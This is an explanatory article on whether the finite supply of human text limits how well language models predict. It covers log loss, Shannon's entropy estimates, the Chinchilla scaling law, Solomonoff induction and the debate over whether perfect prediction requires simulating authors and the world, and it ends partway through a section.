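# Does the amount of training text limit how well language models can predict, and can text written by models extend it?

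## What language models are trained to predict, and what a universal predictor would be

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train one on a very large body of writing, such as web pages, books and computer code, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way, before further training turns them into assistants. The supply of human writing is finite, and researchers have argued for years about whether it limits how well models can predict, and whether training on text generated by models could raise that limit. Much of the argument depends on what a perfect predictor could do, and the mathematics of perfect prediction is decades older than today's models.

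### Tokens and loss

Language models read and predict tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) report in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that a token is four to five characters long, depending on the model and the kind of text.

The log loss of a prediction is the logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text "she put the kettle on the" continues with "stove", and the model gave "stove" a probability of 1/8, the loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A probability of 1/2 would give a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/1000 about 10 bits, and a probability of 1 no loss at all. Machine-learning papers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so 3 bits is about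 2.08 nats. A model's "loss" is the average over a large number of tokens.

The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The losses on single tokens then add up to the loss for the text. This total is also about the size of the compressed file, because a compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store a token of probability p in roughly log₂(1/p) bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys how far this correspondence between prediction and compression goes. It is close to exact in the setting that matters here, where good probabilities yield short files and the file sizes from a good compressor can be turned back into probabilities.

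Even a perfect model has some loss. Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is always one of four, with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies has an average loss of 1.75 bits, while one that gives each word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. Better training can remove the 0.25-bit difference, called the excess loss, but not the other 1.75 bits, because no assignment of probabilities has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. Those 1.75 bits are the irreducible loss, which information theorists call entropy.

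### Measuring the floor for English

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, tried to measure this floor by having people guess letters in a text. He defined the entropy of a language as the limit that the average uncertainty about the next letter approaches as the number of known preceding letters grows. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the uncertainty is about 4 bits per letter if only the letter frequencies are known. Readers can predict far better than letter frequencies alone allow. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) describes a demonstration in which a subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. The misses were mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could go in more directions.

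To measure the entropy, Shannon drew a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had the subject guess each letter until it was right. With about 100 letters of preceding text, the first guess was correct 80 times in 100. He used the share of letters that took one guess, two guesses and so on to derive lower and upper bounds on the entropy of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples were small, and he proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he thought the bound was loose enough to more than offset human error.

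Later estimates still differ. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from an experiment in which people bet on the next letter, 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from a string-matching method. An imperfect predictor's loss is always higher than the entropy, so the higher figures may mostly reflect weaker methods.

Scheibner and colleagues replayed the guessing game with four language models in place of the human subject. At 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau for web text and Wikipedia, though poetry seemed to level off. Part of the drop came from a growing share of tokens that were almost certain once the model had read enough of the document. Shannon had remarked that structure running over paragraphs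 and chapters might make English even more predictable. Some differences between kinds of text may come from what the models were trained on, but the steady decline means that English has no single irreducible loss. The floor depends on the kind of text and the amount of context, and more context lowers it.

### Where the idea of a data limit comes from

The modern worry about running out of text can be traced fairly clearly to a 2022 DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues), which concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers who got ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Developers then built bigger models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues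 checked the 2020 advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They tested their own conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation, including a broad set of exam questions, on which it scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

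One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses, and this formula is what people usually mean by the Chinchilla scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The derivation compares three predictors. The best possible predictor, given the same context, has loss E, the irreducible loss. The best model with only N parameters has a loss that is higher by A/N^α. The model produced by training, after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, has a loss that is higher still by B/D^β, the data term.

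If D is fixed and N grows without limit, the middle term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β. Making the model larger doesn't reduce the data term, so data can be the binding limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that, with balanced growth, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion. They noted that these amounts were far beyond what anyone then used, and called for more work on collecting data.

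The law is a fitted curve, supported by only two comparable runs at large scale. All the runs used in the fit lasted less than one epoch (one pass over the whole dataset), so D measures both how many different tokens the model saw and how many steps it trained for. The formula alone therefore can't separate a shortage of text from a shortage of training. The constant E is an extrapolation. The fit put it at 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token, which at four to five characters per token is roughly half a bit per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. That agreement is at best a reassuring coincidence, since the training mix included code and the context was far longer than 100 letters.

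### A predictor that learns any computable pattern

The Chinchilla curve describes one family of neural networks, transformers, trained in one way. Some other learner might get much more out of the same text. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff first published a theory in 1964 that answers, in an idealised form, how much more.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, measures how complicated the string is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into another. Unlike Shannon's entropy, which is an average over everything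 a source might produce, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string. It can also be defined for a source μ, a rule that gives the probability of each next symbol after any beginning. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities, and a source is computable if such a program exists.

Solomonoff's proposal was to consider every program that could have produced the text so far and to trust the short ones more. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, write the prior probability of a string x as

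P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict, one divides: the probability that symbol a follows x is P(xa)/P(x). There is an equivalent description, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* develops at length. Start with every computable source as a hypothesis, give the simple ones more initial weight, update the weights by Bayes' rule as the text comes in, and predict with the weighted average. This procedure is Solomonoff induction.

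The universal predictor is of interest because a theorem limits its total error. If a computable source μ generates the text, the predictor's total expected excess log loss is at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. This follows from the bound in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* when each source has a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave the first version of the theorem, for squared errors in the probabilities, 14 years after his original proposal. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the total of these squared errors is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

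The proof is short enough to give:

1. The true source μ is one of the hypotheses in the average, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). So the predictor gives any text at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total loss on that text exceeds the loss of μ by no more than K(μ) bits.
3. Total loss is the sum of the losses on single tokens. The excess losses, added up over the entire text, therefore come to at most K(μ) on average.

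Goldberg and colleagues use the same steps to derive a slightly looser form of the bound, in which the total for a source with a program of s bits is at most a constant multiple of s.

K(μ) doesn't grow with the length of the text, so the average excess loss per token falls towards zero. If a source takes a million bits to describe, for example, the average excess after a billion tokens is at most a thousandth of a bit. The same predictor, fixed before any text arrives, achieves this for every computable source without being told which one produced the text, which is why researchers call it a universal predictor. The guarantee covers only excess loss, so if the source is a series of coin tosses, the predictor learns the odds but still can't tell how each toss will land. K(μ) could also be enormous for whatever produces the world's writing, and the bound may then be of little practical use.

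Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that hasn't yet finished the string ever will. One can approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when its output matches the string, but there is no general way to know how far the total is from the true value. The universal predictor is still useful as a standard for judging real learners, and it shows that data would limit even a learner with no other limits.

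### Three limits that people run together

People who say language models are "hitting a wall" could mean any of three different things, and the remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

The learner may have seen too little data. In that case, several sources fit the text so far but imply different continuations, and only more text can distinguish between them. The universal predictor has this limit too, and K(μ) bounds the extra loss it accumulates while learning which source produces the text. The nearest equivalent in the Chinchilla law is the data term.

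The learner may also have too little computing power. For example, a page might print a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so an ideal predictor would have no uncertainty about them. A real model would do hardly better than chance, as long as factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, and reading a million more such pages wouldn't help much. Goldberg and colleagues show that if an efficient program for universal prediction existed, even one restricted to sources that themselves run quickly, then one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to undo) would not exist. Most of cryptography depends on these functions, so there are probably simple, quick-to-run sources that no feasible learner can predict, even with more than enough data to identify them.

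Finally, the context may not contain the information needed for the prediction. If a diary entry reports how a coin landed, and nothing earlier in the diary indicates the result, then no amount of thinking or of training text about other coins will supply the answer. This is irreducible loss in the strict sense. More context lowers it, as Scheibner and colleagues found for long documents.

In practice these categories can be hard to tell apart. A prompt that asks who won a past election doesn't contain the answer, but a model can still give it if the result was in its training data, so what looks like missing context is sometimes missing data. The constants of a scaling law don't separate the categories cleanly either. If a text has structure that every model in the experiment was too weak to use, as with the prime factors, the fit will include it in E as if it were randomness. A model could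 then reach the formula's "irreducible" loss and still have a good deal left to learn.

Two questions remain about the supply of text. The first is whether enough human writing exists to bring models near the true floor. At that point, predicting any better would require modelling the authors and events behind a text in all the detail that shows up in it, which we can call full simulation. The second is whether text generated by models can make up the shortfall if there is too little human writing.

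## The case that predicting text well means modelling whatever produced it

People who doubt that learning from human writing limits language models to human ability usually argue that predicting a text is a different task from writing one, and often a harder one. A good prediction of what someone will write next draws on what they know, what they want and what has happened to them. A perfect predictor would have to take all of this into account. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) had heard the opposing argument from skilled Google engineers, who said that the internet is at human level, so even a huge network that learns from it must stop there.

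### From the next word to its causes

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to explain the idea to Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose a model has processed everything up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. The list of characters narrows the next word to a handful of names, but only the clues can narrow it further. If the model reliably gives the right name a high probability, Sutskever argued, it has understood something significant about the plot. He conceded that "understanding" is a nebulous word. But prediction is easy to measure, so developers can work on it directly.

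In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Sutskever generalized the claim. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text well learns some representation of the process that produced it. Yudkowsky's better-known paraphrase is that text is the shadow of causal processes, and that learning to predict the shadow means learning to predict the processes.

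When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that prediction might only ever match human performance, Sutskever disagreed. He argued that a model could deduce from ordinary people's writing how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to behaviour, and then work out what an imaginary person with far greater mental ability would do. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. This seems less certain than the detective example, because no such person has written anything, so the training loss doesn't measure whether the extrapolation is right.

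The fullest version of the argument came in 2022 from the pseudonymous writer janus, who complained that researchers had hardly considered what would happen if the loss simply kept falling. With the steps spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The expected excess loss is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If p(x) is the true probability that token x comes next and q(x) is the model's, it comes to Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) bits.
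2. The true probabilities depend on the text-generating process, which means the author and the events the author reports.
3. If some feature of that process affects the next token, and the context contains evidence about it, then a model whose predictions ignore the feature has a higher loss than one whose predictions use it.
4. A model with no excess loss therefore predicts as though it had taken every such feature into account.
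5. Human text records people reasoning, planning, arguing and doing science. A perfect predictor would have to get the course of these activities right too, as far as the context allows.

A predictor can also generate text if a program repeatedly samples a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. With a perfect predictor, the results would be statistically indistinguishable from real documents. Janus concluded that people could converse with a working version of anyone, real or fictional, who appears or could have appeared in the training text.

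Janus called such models simulators, and the characters and processes in their output simulacra. Janus compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who fails an exam and one who passes it, so neither result is a measure of the laws. In the same way, a model can produce a brilliant character and a foolish one, and neither shows the most that the model can do. Janus put the upper limit on learning at the regularities that all the texts jointly imply. These may go well beyond the ability of the best single author, just as the laws that physicists inferred from a few orbits apply to any orbit.

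Another pseudonymous writer, DragonGod, built on this simulators thesis and expected text prediction to scale to superintelligence in the limit. Much of what people write reports on the world, so a model that predicts those reports perfectly must have learned a good deal about that world. DragonGod took humanity's recorded knowledge as a lower bound on what a model could learn in the limit. The model would also be able to draw inferences that the record implies but that nobody has yet made. Text prediction differs from most tasks because text covers almost everything people do. However hard developers optimise a program to play Go, they will probably only get a very good Go player. DragonGod granted that text may leave some facts about the world undetermined.

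### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argued against the idea of a human ceiling, pointing out that nothing guarantees that a predictor needs only as much intelligence as the author. His clearest example is the kind of page described earlier, which gives a large number and then its two prime factors. Anyone with a computer can make such a page by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but the model has to find the primes from their product. Another example is a page that gives the hash of a text and then the text. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is easy to calculate and, by design, very hard to reverse.

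In both examples the author worked in the easy direction and then wrote the results in the opposite order. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, argued that this is common because texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records gave the winner before the moves, he said, a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess whenever the text began by saying that White wins. He was replying to another commenter, titotal, who had argued that a model trained only on human games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win.

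Titotal seems closer to the truth about chess. By Bayes' rule, the announcement changes the probability of a move as follows:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

The announcement makes moves that help White more likely, but a move that human players almost never find remains improbable. Even if the move raises White's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, its probability only doubles. The announcement would therefore improve the play without taking it far beyond what people do. Shlomi's point is much stronger for the prime numbers, where the product leaves only one possible pair of factors.

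In some of Yudkowsky's other examples, a person may take an hour to write a rap verse or days to polish an essay, but the model has a fixed number of steps to predict each token. He also argued that predicting exactly which mistake someone will make requires knowing the person and the subject well, even though making the mistake takes no skill. An actress who could do this might perfectly portray a careless person without being careless herself.

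He also cited the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories about events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. Unlike the prime factors, these can't be predicted by computation alone. A paper's methods section contains only part of the information needed to predict its results. A predictor with a better theory than the researchers had could sometimes tell how their experiment came out, but chance and unreported details also affect the result. A news story may give no useful evidence about what comes next, in which case the remaining surprise is irreducible loss.

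Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagined a mind that had read the person's entire social media history and, after seeing the first three words, gave "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for guessing five letters at random. It isn't clear that anyone's posting history contains the 21 bits of evidence about a nonsense word needed to make up that difference. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that such a mind belongs in philosophical thought experiments, and that a system with limited resources would be unlikely to use them on a prediction like this.

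The prime number example is enough to refute the argument for a human ceiling, because it shows that the loss can keep falling as a model becomes more capable than the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. He therefore thought it would be surprising if GPTs, his general name for such models, ended up thinking the way humans do.

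### Resolution, and why varied text might favour a model of the world

The argument so far concerns only how good the predictions are. Two networks could make the same predictions in very different ways, and one might have learned only which words tend to follow which. In 2021 Leo Gao, a member of the open research collective EleutherAI, gave a reason to expect models trained on enough varied data to learn more than that.

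Gao's central concept is resolution. Many different states of the world could lead to the same text, and a dataset has high resolution if only a few states are compatible with it. For example, the sentence "the coin landed heads" is true of countless tosses, with different coins, hands and rooms, but a video of one toss rules out nearly all the others. Gao also described resolution as the amount of evidence about the universe that an ideal reasoner would get from the data, which connects it to Solomonoff induction.

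He described three things a model of Wikipedia might contain. It could consist of correlations between words. It could represent the things that articles describe, such as geese and sunsets, and the thoughts of the people who observe and write about them. Or it could track every particle on Earth, including those in the editors. All three could in principle produce the same articles. For Wikipedia alone, modelling word correlations takes by far the least computation.

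If a large collection of tweets is added to the dataset, a model of word correlations has to learn them almost from scratch, apart from some grammar, because on the surface they have little in common with encyclopedia articles. A model of people and things can reuse most of what it has, because the same kinds of people write both. The particle model needs only one tiny change, to record that the dataset now includes tweets. Gao expected that as books, images, video and scientific data were added, the amount a model must learn to capture the surface would grow quickly, while the amount needed to capture what lies behind it would grow much more slowly.

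Gao didn't write this as a formula, but a simple one captures it. Suppose there are n very different kinds of data. Learning the surface patterns of each kind costs s, for a total of ns. A model of the world costs W once, plus a smaller amount r for each kind, to cover how the world gives rise to that sort of data. Its total is W + nr. The world model is cheaper when

n > W/(s − r).

With s = 50 and r = 10, it becomes worthwhile after 25 kinds of data if W = 1,000, and after 25,000 if W = 1,000,000.

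Gao illustrated this with a coin toss. If the data record only heads or tails, a random number generator is a more efficient model than the physics of a spinning coin. If the data are high-definition videos of the toss, it may be more efficient to simulate the coin and work out what the video should look like.

The formula also shows where the argument could fail. The different kinds of data have to share enough structure for r to be well below s, which seems likely for text by and about people. Training also has to find the shorter description, and nothing guarantees that it will. Gao presented this as intuition, with little experimental evidence either way. His best evidence was the discovery of multimodal neurons, parts of a network that respond to the same concept in different media. This shows that a network can combine different sources into one representation, but not that it usually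 does.

Gao expected models to settle on concepts at roughly the level people use, rather than simulate atoms, because even the richest data anyone could collect are very coarse compared with the physical world. He cared about this because of AI safety. A model of surface patterns might pass every familiar test and then fail when the world changed, while a model with human-like concepts might contain a usable representation of human values.

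In what Gao called the strong capabilities scenario, the loss keeps following the scaling law until it reaches the irreducible loss, or gets close enough at a reasonable cost. By then the model has learned about the people who write, and the parts of the world they can observe, in as much detail as text permits. Developers would only need to make existing models larger. Gao took this scenario seriously because larger models were learning more from each token than smaller ones, and because people who bet that neural networks would never manage some task had a poor record. In his weak scenario, the loss levels off too early or falls too slowly to be worth the cost.

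The strong scenario worried Gao because it might arrive with little warning. Log loss rewards grammar more than sound logic, because grammar affects nearly every token and logic only some of them. A model that writes grammatical but false paragraphs gets a lower loss than one that writes true but ungrammatical ones. Gao therefore expected models to learn vocabulary, names and even typical typos first. Reasoning might improve only slowly over several orders of magnitude of scale, then quickly once the easier gains had run out, and the loss curve could look smooth throughout.

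### Simulating the text and simulating the world

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticized the simulators thesis in a review. He accepted that a model could get a perfect loss by perfectly simulating the Earth, including the creation of its own training data. But he argued that this would take far too much computing power for anything close to it to be happening inside GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote. He also argued that the hash example counts against the thesis. The person who posted the hash started with the original text, while the model sees the hash first and has to work out the text from it. Simulating the person's thoughts in order doesn't help the model do this, because the person never had to.

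Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, replied that Habryka was criticising a claim the thesis doesn't make. In Steiner's reading, the text is what changes at each step of the simulation, and the model supplies the rule for changing it. He called it a mistake to think that the model represents the physical state of the Earth, moves it forward in time and reads off the next word. A model that writes like a certain person has learned patterns that can sustain that kind of writing, but this doesn't mean that a simulated mind is thinking inside it.

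Habryka then wondered whether the idea still had any content, since almost any system that works in steps would count as a simulator in this sense. Steiner answered by comparing a language model with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A language model given the start of a text will try to continue in the same manner. But if AlphaZero is given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it will continue with the moves it calculates to be strongest, whether or not Carlsen would have played them. Janus later sided with the modest reading, and said that people who found the original claims controversial had mostly misunderstood them.

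Steiner's distinction makes the thesis much easier to defend, but it also limits what anyone can infer from a low loss. A perfect predictor must match the author's behaviour wherever it shows up in text, but it needn't match the author's brain or the order in which the author thought. Weather forecasting came up as a parallel in the same discussion. Government forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours, whereas DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast from past weather without these calculations.

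### How far training has to follow the reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that models are predictors and that in the limit they would be much smarter than humans. But he thought the loss did not determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say.

Christiano's example was a news story with an unknown outcome. A model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict how a person would reason about it step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, then some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. If the direct prediction is better, the model has found something that the written reasoning lacks. Christiano thought in 2023 that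 each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work.

Whether a model copies human reasoning or reasons independently affects whether human ability is a ceiling for it. A model that mainly copies can still work faster and draw on more reading than any one person, but its methods come from the text. Christiano granted that near the limit the model would have to be smart in its own right, and copying would be almost useless to it. He expected AI to transform the world well before then, so experiments are needed to find the balance between copying and independent reasoning.

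He also argued that we can learn little about real models from how hard perfect prediction is. In a version of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no skill. Similarly, a model can predict text very well without making any progress on the hardest parts.

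Kulveit raised a related objection. The brain's work includes predicting what the senses will report next, and Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* closely compares this to the training of language models. Predicting the senses perfectly would require understanding everything in the universe that can be understood. Humans have always had this unlimited task and have remained human, so we can't infer how capable a learner will become from the fact that its task is unlimited. Kulveit thought the outcome depended on how a system divides its limited resources. He noted that people also try to predict lottery numbers, and that we can infer very little about their abilities from this.

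Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve the task. On that reading he is right, and Kulveit accepted the conclusion but rejected the comparison of difficulty Yudkowsky had used to reach it. Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about the post. One complained that its title makes a claim about the models when the post proves something about the training task. The same reviewer thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were no longer training models only to predict human text.

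Logic therefore establishes only the target of training. The true probabilities minimise the expected loss and reflect every influence on the text that the context gives evidence about, and some of them are too hard for any human to work out. Whether training brings a model close to those probabilities, and what happens inside a model that gets close, are empirical questions.

A model whose average loss is only slightly above the lowest possible loss can still miss many inferences. In Sutskever's detective novel, a model that uses the clues might give the culprit's name a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A model that only narrows the name to three equally likely suspects gives it a third, for a loss of 1.58 bits. The difference is 1.43 bits on one token, which adds about 0.000014 bits to the average loss per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens. A model 0.01 bits per token above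 the lowest possible loss has 1,000 bits of excess loss over the same novel, enough to miss the culprit and some 700 other inferences of the same size.

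## The case that finite text leaves models short of full simulation

Even if a perfect predictor of text would have to model authors and events, training on existing text may not produce anything close to one. The text may be consistent with too many different worlds, or lack information that some predictions need. A model may also run out of text while it is still learning easy patterns, before it learns to reason. Much of the best support for these doubts comes from people who expect prediction to achieve a great deal, including DragonGod, janus, Gao and Sutskever.

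### Text that fits many possible worlds

DragonGod attached several caveats to the forecast that text prediction would scale to superintelligence. Human writing may be compatible with more than one possible universe, in which case a model could predict it perfectly by learning only what those universes have in common. Features of the world that nobody has noticed may be impossible to learn from text, even in principle. People also have a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how a baker tells by touch that dough is ready. DragonGod guessed that people have not written most of it down, and that some of what they have recorded is hard to access or badly organised for training.

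Sutskever raised a possible example when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man was still articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions may give people an early sense of whether a decision is good. Sutskever thought a model might be able to learn something equivalent from human text, but he wasn't sure.

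Underdetermination doesn't always make predictions worse. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same text forever, a model can't make a wrong prediction by confusing them. DragonGod argued that this applies to subjective experience, to the extent that it leaves no trace in language, and so became less worried that accurate prediction would require a model to create conscious minds. Predictions can go wrong when two worlds agree on everything written so far but differ in what people will write next, which is the shortage of data described earlier.

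Linguists have a related dispute about whether anyone could learn meaning from text alone. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and reads the messages between two people, but never sees the world they are writing about. They argued that it couldn't learn what the messages mean. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, gave this kind of argument a mathematical form. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words, and C the context, which is everything else that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the words are known is

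H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. It is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the ambiguity that only context can resolve. In Wittgenstein's example, a builder shouts "Slab!" and his workmates know from the context that he wants them to bring him one, which they couldn't know from the word alone.

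Their first theorem turns this uncertainty into a ceiling. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the words alone satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event of probability p. Suppose a Mandarin sentence leaves out its subject, as Mandarin often does, and the words alone make "I", "you" and "she" equally likely. Then H(M | U) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the formula allows a success rate of only one third, the same as blind guessing. If everyone present can see who is meant, all 1.58 bits come from the context. The ceiling applies to any way of representing the words, even by a perfect learner that has read an infinite amount of text. A second theorem covers continuous meanings, such as shades of colour.

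However, the result concerns the meaning of a single utterance, not text prediction. It also counts the earlier conversation as context, and some of that context is usually in a language model's input. Context that was never written down affects the loss only if it influences what people go on to write, and then its effect is part of the irreducible loss. Cheng and Cotterell also point out that developers no longer train leading models on text alone. Human ratings of a model's answers, for example, provide information about whether communication succeeded.

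In 1967 Mark Gold proved a related impossibility result, that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences can't in general be sure of finding the grammar. Researchers got around this by setting an easier goal. A language model learns how probable sentences are, and doesn't have to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones exactly. Similarly, a predictor can do well without working out exactly which world it is in.

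In experiments, models have learned more from text alone than the octopus story suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern that matches human colour perception. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid world written out as text. The model could then handle direction words that weren't among the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction, so it was probably using a structure that the words share with real space.

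People born blind also learn about appearances largely from language. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), their knowledge of what animals look like matches that of sighted people in most respects, but not on colour.

The best reply to underdetermination is to add images, video and measurements, which rule out many of the worlds that text leaves open. Gao's argument about resolution relied on this. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, which had learned from text, with GPT-4, which had also learned from images. Both models rated 4,442 words on scales that people had already used, such as how pleasant a word is and how strongly one experiences what it names through sight or by moving one's legs. On the emotional and other less physical scales, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.64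 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, it was 0.35 and 0.57.

GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. On the visual scale, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Images probably explain only part of the gain, because GPT-4 also differed from its predecessor in ways that OpenAI didn't disclose, and the correlation for leg movements rose too, from 0.38 to 0.58.

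Newer models still differ from people in how they connect abstract concepts to experience. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two cognitive science experiments on 21 models and found that this difference was large and consistent. However, it also found features related to such experience inside Google's Gemma models, so at least some of the structure is there. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) similarly argues that text loses information about the world, and that language models have absorbed a great deal of knowledge from text but lack a "physics engine" to run that knowledge.

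Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and concluded that training on language alone will never produce human-level AI. He based this on a calculation, reported by Nature in December 2024, that a person would need 170,000 years to read the roughly ten trillion tokens used to train a modern model, while a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data by looking around. This comparison counts raw data, though, and most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. Children born blind also grow up to reason and talk like other people, so the volume of visual data can't be essential to intelligence.

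### Information that isn't in the text

Janus had two reservations about the idea that a falling loss leads to general intelligence. Some of the necessary predictions might be too hard even for much larger models of the same kind. Alternatively, datasets and context windows might contain too little information for a model to improve on some of those predictions, so the irreducible loss would be above the level at which general intelligence appears. Janus hadn't seen enough evidence for either possibility to stop worrying about where prediction might lead.

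The worry about difficulty concerns computing power. One of DragonGod's commenters doubted that GPT-3 could simulate a conscious mind, whatever its training, because it performs so few steps to predict each token. Another pointed out that even a small fixed program can carry out any computation if it has enough space for notes. Reasoning models now use this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Notes don't make every problem feasible, though, and finding the prime factors is probably still infeasible.

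More computing can't supply missing information, but more context sometimes can, as the steady fall in loss over long documents suggests. People lack this information too. A historian may have no idea who wrote an unsigned letter, but that doesn't make the historian less intelligent. So a high irreducible loss doesn't by itself prevent a model from becoming as capable as a person, or more so. It also doesn't rule out full simulation, which requires a model to capture only the detail that shows up in text.

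For janus's worry to come true, the missing information would have to be what a model needs to learn to reason. This is possible because published proofs and scientific papers mostly leave out the false starts, so a model might see many conclusions and relatively little of the thinking behind them.

### Reasoning may come last

Extended far enough, the 2020 scaling law predicted a loss of zero, which is impossible because language is partly unpredictable. The trend therefore had to break somewhere. Gao's weak scenario is that it might break too early, so that models would keep improving but never model the world well enough to be really useful, and developers would eventually give up. Because nobody knows the irreducible loss, it would be hard to tell whether a model had stopped short of it or was approaching it very slowly.

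Because log loss rewards grammar and names more than logic, a model might use up its capacity before it learns to reason. Gao also said that people might be hard to model, or that current networks and training methods might be unable to learn such things, though he thought researchers would soon overcome any such limits in the networks or methods.

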